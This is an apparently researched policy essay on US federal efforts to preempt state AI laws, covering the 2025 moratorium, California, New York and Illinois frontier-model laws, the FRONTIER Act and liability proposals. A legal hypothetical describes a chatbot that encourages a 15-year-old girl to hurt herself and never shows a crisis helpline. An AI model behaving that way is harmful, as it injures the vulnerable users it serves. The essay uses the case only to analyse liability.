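By contrast, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of that value. Market value reflects investors' guesses about future profits, so the company could not spend it on lawyers. Still, investors paid that price without waiting for Congress to remove the threat of state regulation.

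Many AI companies are small, and the argument that legal costs fall hardest on start-ups applies to them as much as it did to the young web companies that Engine surveyed. But a legislature can exempt small firms, as the European Union did in 2022. Similarly, the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they reserve many duties for those with large revenues, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Cloud and Oxera studies of start-ups therefore offer little support for a ban that would have protected the largest developers from laws written only for them.

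Size also affects whether a temporary ban becomes permanent. The internet access companies needed several years to become powerful enough to win permanent protection, while the AI companies would have had that power from the start.

### What ten years means at this speed

METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

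At one doubling every 3.6 months, task length doubles 10 times in three years, which multiplies it by 1,024. A 27-hour task becomes one of about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Over ten years, task length doubles 33⅓ times, which multiplies it by about 10.8 billion. The 27-hour task then becomes one that would take a person about 146 million working years.

The ten-year figure is not a forecast, because nobody could set or check a task that long, and a trend seldom continues unchanged for ten years. Small errors in the doubling time also produce very large errors over ten years. If it were 7.2 months instead of 3.6, the increase would be 32-fold over three years and about 104,000-fold over ten. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the length of task a model can complete does not show how many people will use it or how much harm it will do. The arithmetic is useful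 only for comparing the two terms. Even at the slower rate, a ten-year ban would last through far more change than a three-year one, and legislators could not know in 2025 what they were agreeing not to regulate.

Supporters of waiting can use the same figures. A detailed rule for the chatbots of 2025 might have become obsolete within two years, as Congress's first definition of internet access did within six. But a ban is also an early rule, and its length is hard to get right. Congress gave spaceflight regulators eight years to learn, but almost nobody flew in that time, so they had little to learn from. With AI, the risk is that a ten-year learning period would continue long after regulators had seen enough to act.

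Views on AI regulation in Washington changed quickly in 2026, when the House version of the moratorium would still have had about nine years to run. Representative Jay Obernolte supported the moratorium in 2025. A year later he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal safety law for advanced models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) traces the wider shift to Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model unusually skilled at computer attacks. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use a related model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock complains that officials had to improvise with powers that nobody had designed for AI.

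### Laws already in force

The AI moratorium would have suspended existing laws, whereas the tax ban at first spared the access taxes that states already collected. *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (O'Donoghue, 2025) gives several examples besides the hiring and disclosure laws that Haykel examined. The moratorium would probably have suspended Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the voice-and-likeness law that Senator Blackburn wanted to keep, and Wisconsin's 2023 rule that political advertisements must disclose AI-generated content. New York's restrictions on addictive social media feeds for children were also at risk because of how the state defined an algorithmic feed. O'Donoghue estimated that the ban would affect thousands of state AI laws. That is much too high for enacted laws that regulate AI directly, because the large counts of 2025 were of bills.

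Economists could compare the few states that went on taxing internet access with the rest. A ban on enforcing every state's AI laws would have allowed no such comparison, so legislators would have reached the end of the ten years with little evidence about which AI rules work.

Supporters also cited older precedents. Frazier and Thierer pointed to the 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airlines' fares, routes and services, a similar 1994 law for trucking, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred states from keeping companies out of the telephone business. These laws show that Congress often removes state rules to create a national market. But federal agencies already regulated aircraft safety and telephone companies, and in 2025 no agency had comparable responsibility for AI. O'Donoghue noted that when tobacco companies asked Congress to override state rules on smoking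 in 1965, they accepted that they would need some federal law in return, which took the form of warning labels.

### A teenager harmed by a chatbot

Suppose a state requires chatbots to show a crisis helpline whenever a child mentions self-harm. A 15-year-old girl there talks to a chatbot for three months. It never shows the helpline, it encourages her to hurt herself, and she suffers permanent injuries. Her parents sue the company.

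Under ordinary law, the parents can claim that the company designed the chatbot badly and failed to warn them of the danger. They can also argue that breaking the helpline law was itself negligent, a theory called negligence per se. Four of the eight cases in the California motion use that kind of argument. The company will probably answer, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, that something else caused the harm. If a judge lets the claims proceed, the parents can demand the company's records and may get a jury trial, though they might still lose.

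If Congress had given chatbot makers an immunity like Section 230 that covered their products' own words, the company would ask a judge to dismiss the parents' case at the start. If the judge agreed, the parents would see no records. They would also have no other author to sue, whereas someone harmed by a forum post can at least sue the user who wrote it. In the western states, a company whose request a judge wrongly refused would have to wait until the end of the case to appeal, because of an August 2026 ruling that Cope (2026) criticised in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*.

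The result under the 2025 moratorium depends on who was right about the savings clause.

| | Ordinary law | Section 230-style immunity for chatbots | 2025 text, Frazier and Thierer's reading | 2025 text, Senate Democrats' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for bad design and failure to warn | Can proceed | End at the outset | Can proceed | Barred for ten years |
| Claim based on the helpline law | Can proceed | Ends at the outset | Probably barred | Barred |
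| State's power to enforce the helpline law | Yes | Probably none | None for ten years | None for ten years |
| Access to the company's records | Yes, if a claim survives | No | Yes, if a claim survives | No |

Even on the more generous reading, the moratorium would have weakened the parents' case, because they could not have used the helpline law as a standard for judging the company's conduct. They would have had to persuade a jury without it that a careful company would have shown the number. On the Democrats' reading, if the injury happened just after the ban began, the girl would have been 25 by the time the courts could hear her claim, and most states' deadlines for such suits would probably have passed.

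The moratorium would also have mattered before the lawsuit. A state that could enforce the helpline law might have fined the company after the first complaints, and the girl might have seen the helpline number.

### The state laws a ban would have stopped

After the Senate rejected the moratorium, three large states passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act followed, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in summer 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Illinois also requires independent audits.

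Under any reading, the 2025 text would have made all three unenforceable, because they apply only to AI developers and impose documentation duties, which the text specifically listed. Frazier and Thierer cited the New York bill and an earlier Illinois one as examples of what the moratorium should prevent. The moratorium would have barred enforcement but not enactment, so a state could have passed such a law and waited until 2035 to enforce it, but few legislators would have made the effort.

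The effect of the version Cruz revised on 25 June is less certain, because a state could perhaps have refused the federal money and kept its laws. O'Donoghue saw signs that California might do so. If California had refused the money and New York and Illinois had taken it, SB 53 might exist without the other two states' laws.

The ban would also have affected other kinds of AI laws. The House text protected only criminal penalties, so it would have suspended Minnesota's civil statute against "nudification" tools, which use AI to make sexual images of real people. xAI has sued to block the statute, but a judge has refused its request more than once. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the court noted that the state had passed the law "democratically and nearly unanimously" and that xAI did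 not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images.

It is harder to say what the country would have lost without the three laws on advanced models. Bullock, who works on risks from advanced AI and favours regulating it, wrote that companies can comply with SB 53 by publishing documents with little substance, and gave xAI's short framework as an example. He also thought Illinois could not properly supervise its auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. Many developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The laws' direct effect on safety so far may therefore be small.

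State laws' influence on federal policy is easier to see. Bullock found that some transparency provisions in the Obernolte and Trahan draft were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53, and the Future of Privacy Forum agreed that the draft closely tracked the state laws. Because no ban was in place, Congress could copy duties that a legislature had already debated and companies were already following, though it might have found similar wording in the companies' voluntary commitments. The draft has not become law, and it would override the state laws for three years. Similarly, states legislated on sexual deepfakes before Congress did.

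### The cost of fifty rulebooks

Supporters of the moratorium reply that state experiments raise companies' costs. A company that operates nationally may have to follow the law of every state where it has customers. Frazier and Thierer argued that the cost of complying with even two states' reporting and audit rules would add up, especially for small laboratories and start-ups, though they did not estimate it. O'Donoghue, who opposed the moratorium, agreed that this is a real problem. Colorado and Utah, for example, wrote different disclosure requirements, so a company needs a separate process for each. A company with a large legal department can manage that, but a start-up pays proportionately more.

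O'Donoghue knew of no two state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. When rules differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. Bullock, for example, describes the transparency requirements in the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models as substantially identical. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours, so a developer that always reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. That developer writes one safety plan, though it still has to deal with three governments and file the ownership information that New York and Illinois require.

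The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on hiring, lending, chatbots and consumer disclosure, which cover many more companies and differ more between states. A start-up that sells hiring software cannot always comply everywhere by following the strictest rule, because states may require different wording for the same notice. It could then need a version for each state, even if no two laws contradict each other. Nobody has measured how much this costs AI companies, and the internet tax ban offers little guidance because Congress never let a patchwork of taxes develop.

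Opponents and supporters of the moratorium agreed more than the debate suggested, because both saw benefits in national rules. In *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived*, Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph (2025) argued that states face different risks and that uniformity is not always desirable, but that national standards could guarantee basic protections and reduce uncertainty for companies, as long as states could go further. Frazier and Thierer wanted uniform rules and were willing to stop the states from regulating before Congress had written any.

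## Shorter, narrower and conditional alternatives to a ten-year ban on state AI laws

Supporters of the AI moratorium tried again within months of losing the Senate vote. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. That month President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congress did not adopt the language, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead.

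The main drafts since then have come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. These drafts would block fewer state laws than the moratorium and replace them with federal duties on AI developers.

| Proposal | Length of the ban | State laws it would block | Federal duties in return | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House text (May 2025) | Ten years | Nearly all AI-specific rules | None | Struck by the Senate |
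| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise (June 2025) | Five years | AI-specific rules outside a list of protected subjects | None | Abandoned |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Three years | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Sponsors' summary gives no end date | New duties on developers in three areas | The same, plus emergency orders | Not passed by the House |
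| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Not settled until the full text appears | Laws weaker than the federal rules | Based on the FRONTIER Act | Summary published on 19 November |

### How long the ban would last

Halving the ban from ten years to five, as Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to do, would have reduced its value to AI companies by less than it seems. By Gersen's arithmetic, if each year's benefit is worth 90 per cent of the previous year's, a five-year protection is worth 4.1 times the first year's benefit and a ten-year one 6.5 times. If companies also expect a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time, the five-year protection is worth 8.7 times and the ten-year one 9.5 times. A shorter term greatly reduces the value only if companies doubt that Congress will renew the protection.

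The Great American AI Act cut the term to three years. Expiry would have forced Congress "to remain engaged on this issue", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Congress also set the internet tax ban to expire after three years, but later renewed it several times in spending bills without debating its terms.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that, under the June draft, the powers of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that would run the new federal rules, would expire after three years along with the ban on state AI laws. The tax ban had no similar provision. AI companies would have needed Congress to renew the ban on state AI laws, and people worried about AI's dangers would have needed it to renew CAISI's powers, so each side would have had something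 to trade. The nuclear liability cap also gave both sides a reason to want renewal, because critics of nuclear power wanted to keep its compensation fund.

That history also suggests that Congress would probably have renewed the whole package, as Bullock feared. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he thought the draft could lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely. He worried less about existing state laws than about the ones states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

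The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives no end date for the bill's limits on state law. If the bill has none either, its limits are narrower than a ten-year ban but have no time limit, and states that came to regret them would need Congress to pass a repeal, as critics of Section 230 have for 30 years.

### Which state laws the ban would cover

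The 2025 House text covered almost any state rule on AI. The June 2026 draft covered only rules on what developers do before releasing an AI model, such as choosing training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would also preserve common-law claims, including product liability. That would have settled the question that divided Frazier and Thierer from the Senate Democrats in 2025, at least for suits based on general law.

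Trahan's office named two California laws that the June draft would preempt. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. Part of SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would replace that requirement with voluntary standards.

It was unclear which other state laws the draft would preempt. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt all three, while the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that it would not override them. DLA Piper's reading fits the text better,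 since all three laws put duties on developers.

Bullock traced much of the uncertainty to the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing preemption statute, so no court has interpreted it. He thought its breadth fell between that of two phrases courts know. "Relating to" is very broad and covers any state law with a connection to the subject. "Expressly regulates", from the federal law on junk email, covers only a state law whose text names the subject. Bullock thought "specifically regulating" would probably lead judges to consider what a law does in practice.

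He supported this with cases under other federal statutes. *National Meat Association v. Harris* concerned a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", even though it was written as a rule for sellers. By the same reasoning, a state could not protect a rule on AI development from preemption by presenting it as a rule on release.

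A state rule requiring chatbots to show a crisis helpline when a child mentions self-harm would probably survive, because a company can add the helpline to its app without changing the model. But if the state also forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, and a company can reliably comply only by retraining its model, a judge could treat that rule as a regulation of development. Bullock put several child-safety laws in this doubtful category, including Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. He thought the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law that, among other things, prohibits developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

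Bullock based his prediction on comparisons with other statutes, some of them more broadly worded, so a court might read the phrase more narrowly than he expected. Experience with internet laws supports his concern that one undefined word can have large effects. The decision in *Zeran* depended on the meaning of "publisher", and states still dispute what counts as a "similar" sale under the tax act.

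Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to revise the text, and the resulting FRONTIER Act omits the phrase. The act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas it would itself regulate: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It preserves generally applicable law, rules for people and companies that use or deploy AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules on their own purchases.

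Bullock had argued in print that the June draft was harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. He later called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted to fix some flaws. The quote comes from *What They're Saying*, a press release of favourable reactions from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill. Sponsors choose praise for such releases, but Bullock's change of view is notable given his earlier criticism.

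Read alone, the word "new" in the July wording could spare existing state laws, as the tax ban's grandfather clause did. But the sponsors say in their summary that the clause is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, accepts the summary and concludes that the bill would override these laws. A company and a state could each find support for their position, and a judge would have to choose between the text and its sponsors' stated aim.

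### What developers would owe in return

In 1998 Congress banned some internet taxes and asked a commission to design a replacement, but the replacement never came. The FRONTIER Act includes a replacement in the same bill as its own ban. The bill's duties increase with a developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks; report critical safety incidents |
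| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from models used only inside the company |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a federally licensed verification organisation to assess, continuously, whether the company's precautions are adequate |

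The June draft defined a large developer by revenue alone, at more than $500 million a year. The new test covers a company that spends heavily on AI before it earns much.

A developer that broke these duties could have to pay up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation lasting a year. California's law allows up to $1 million per violation. The US Attorney General could enforce the rules, as could state attorneys general who opt in, but states could no longer write these rules themselves.

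The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses it only internally. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new written finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Federal officials could restrict a model on these grounds only through this procedure, leaving less room for improvised measures like the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June 2026.

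The bill's duties fit its ban reasonably well because the bill focuses on disasters. A catastrophic risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide falls outside that definition, and the savings clauses leave that harm to state law.

The ban and the federal duties do not match perfectly. The federal bill would not require an audit of a company that has trained a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $50 million, and the ban appears to stop states from requiring one too. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds by regulation, and the sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising a threshold would free more companies from federal duties, and whether states could then regulate those companies would depend on whether the ban narrowed too.

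The standard for adequate precautions is also loose. Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a risk that many people would find unacceptable. Bullock complained that the June draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. Under the July summary, a verifier must refer imminent dangers to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the summary lists no consequence for inadequate precautions that pose no imminent danger.

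Some people who otherwise support the bill worry about its timing. Officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and once the rules were written, verifiers would still need licences and staff. If the ban took effect when the president signed the bill, states would lose their rules before the federal ones were working. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in Trahan's collection, praised the bill but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related complaint in its title.

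Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the 2025 moratorium, argues that the government should do the first assessments because no independent market of private assessors exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also favoured considering a government-run system, since there are only about five leading laboratories. It examined a framework under which a federal agency would test each model before release but could not block it, and developers could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. How well such a rule works depends on the agency's staff. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its current $15 million.

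Bullock saw a reason to accept some of these weaknesses. He expects serious AI risks to eventually require federal action, because states lack the expertise and authority to manage national security, and agencies need years to build that capacity. But he acknowledged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. Replacing a state law with a federal duty that officials choose not to enforce would leave the same gap as the 2025 moratorium.

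The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act dropped that protection. Reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. *Congress moves at tech pace* called the protection the June draft's best-thought-out provision and noted that under the FRONTIER Act an employee could report an incident to the government but still lose their job for doing so. Bullock had thought the June provision added little, because it protected only people who reported violations of federal law, whom Californian law already protects. It did not cover an employee who disclosed a grave danger that broke no law.

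Industry objected to different parts of the June draft. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group that generally supported it, told Roll Call that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets. OpenAI was more welcoming. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes "reverse federalism," in which states converge on a common set of rules that becomes the basis for a national standard. The sponsors did roughly this when they copied parts of California's law. A large company can support such a standard without changing much, since it already has to follow the state versions.

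### Whether states could be stricter

Critics of the June draft objected mostly to its effect on future state laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it justified preempting the states. When the sponsors introduced the narrower bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that it would preempt state safeguards.

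On 19 November 2026 Trahan moved towards them. She published a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the summary calls for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

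Incident reporting deadlines illustrate the difference between a ceiling and a floor. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A 15-day ceiling would override the 72-hour deadline, while a floor would leave it in place, and a developer operating nationally would still have to meet it.

Other comparisons are harder. One state might require government tests where the federal bill requires private verifiers, or demand more frequent audits by less qualified auditors. Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether each law was "more protective". If a judge decided, companies could challenge every strict state law by arguing that it was merely different rather than more protective.

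A floor also gives AI companies much less of what they want. Their main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with fifty rulebooks, and a floor removes only the rules that a company meeting the federal standard could already satisfy. Obernolte has worked for broad preemption for more than a year and has little reason to prefer a floor. But a floor would be the easiest design to correct if the federal rules proved too weak, because a state could act without waiting for Congress. Most of the suits that eventually narrowed Section 230 used state law in this way.

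### Pressure on the states without a new law

Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, was the Trump administration's attempt to limit state AI laws without Congress. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to sue over state AI laws. States whose AI laws count as "onerous" would also lose access to federal broadband money left over for purposes other than building networks.

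An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot cancel a state statute. The task force can only sue, and must then persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The order also threatens states' funding, but the Senate voted down a similar link between broadband money and state AI laws in 2025, and a state that lost money under the order could cite that vote.

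On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that a federal law displaces a state law without an explicit provision to do so. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts do not have to follow that interpretation.

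Colorado had already changed the law that the FTC used as its example. Its 2024 act faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Before any court ruled on them, the legislature replaced the act with one based mainly on notices to consumers, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits probably helped, but they were not the only cause. Polis had been sympathetic to federal preemption in 2025, and Colorado's legislators had amended the act before. Still, the threat of litigation can change a law without setting a precedent, much as some websites closed whole sections before any court had interpreted the 2018 sex-trafficking law. Other states did not follow Colorado. Six months after Trump's order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were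 increasingly passing the kind of law he had warned against.

Judges have decided little about the administration's theories. In late November, Broadband Breakfast asked whether the task force or the FTC's argument would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute. Minnesota's early success against xAI over the state's "nudification" ban does not settle whether the federal government can use existing law to remove state AI rules in general.

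### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an article in the legal journal Lawfare. Republicans would then lack the majority they used in 2025 to try to pass a moratorium through budget reconciliation. The article predicts that the patchwork of state AI laws will continue, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

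That standard would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto gives Congress a reason to choose lighter rules. The threat could equally lead to no law at all, because Democrats may accept only a floor and Trump only a ceiling.

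Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and went to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

Congressional deadlock preserved the industry's protection under Section 230, but on AI it leaves state laws in place, and each year more companies build their procedures around those laws. Jung, a lawyer at the technology think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would require bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved, and the election made that more obviously true.

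### Proposals about lawsuits

Several proposals deal with liability for harm caused by AI, and they resemble the internet shields more closely than the moratorium did. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a non-binding legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It recommended barring states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

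The clause follows the logic of Section 230, that the wrongdoer rather than the service should be liable for the harm. Its reach would depend on what "penalise" means. If the word covered only fines, Minnesota could not punish the maker of a tool that users employ to create illegal sexual images, but a victim could still sue. If it covered damages too, the clause could end suits like the one the Tennessee teenagers brought against xAI. The clause would give a chatbot company little protection in a suicide case, because usually no third party has broken the law.

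As on the internet, a person who misuses an AI model may be anonymous or have no money. A developer can also do more than a forum to prevent some misuse, because it decides what its model will refuse to do. A rule that excused developers regardless of their precautions would remove one reason to take them.

The RISE Act, introduced in June 2025 by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would give AI developers a conditional shield from civil suits over errors. It covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in serving their clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents explaining how the model works, what it was designed to do and where it fails, and keep them up to date. The shield would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

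A patient harmed by a bad diagnosis could still sue the doctor, who normally has insurance, so someone able to pay would remain responsible. This answers part of the objection to the White House clause. The conditions would lead to the same disputes as the copyright safe harbour. A patient could argue that the developer had hidden a known defect, and a judge might have to allow discovery to find out whether it had. Doctors would also bear losses from flaws that only the developer could have found. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in January.

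State legislators have proposed similar bargains. California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence in some injury suits if an approved private body had certified them, but it stalled in the state Senate in 2025. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers of advanced models from liability for mass casualties and other very large losses if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Illinois instead enacted the audit requirements of SB 315. SB 3444 would have required much less of companies than the copyright safe harbour does, because a company could have qualified by publishing documents, without having to stop harms it learned about.

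The Institute for Security and Technology argued for keeping liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as a backstop to federal testing. The FRONTIER Act is closer to that position. According to its summary, the bill gives developers no immunity for compliance and leaves generally applicable law in place. A company sued after a disaster could still tell a jury that it had passed its audits. That may be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but it would not end the case before discovery.

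Other bills would make it easier to sue over harm from AI. In 2023, Josh Hawley proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230. In September 2025, he and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people injured by defective ones sue in federal court. Marsha Blackburn's bill combines easier suits with preemption of state law. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty on AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. Congress has enacted none of these.

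California has gone further than Congress. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new right to sue, and a company can still dispute what caused the injury or show that it took reasonable care.
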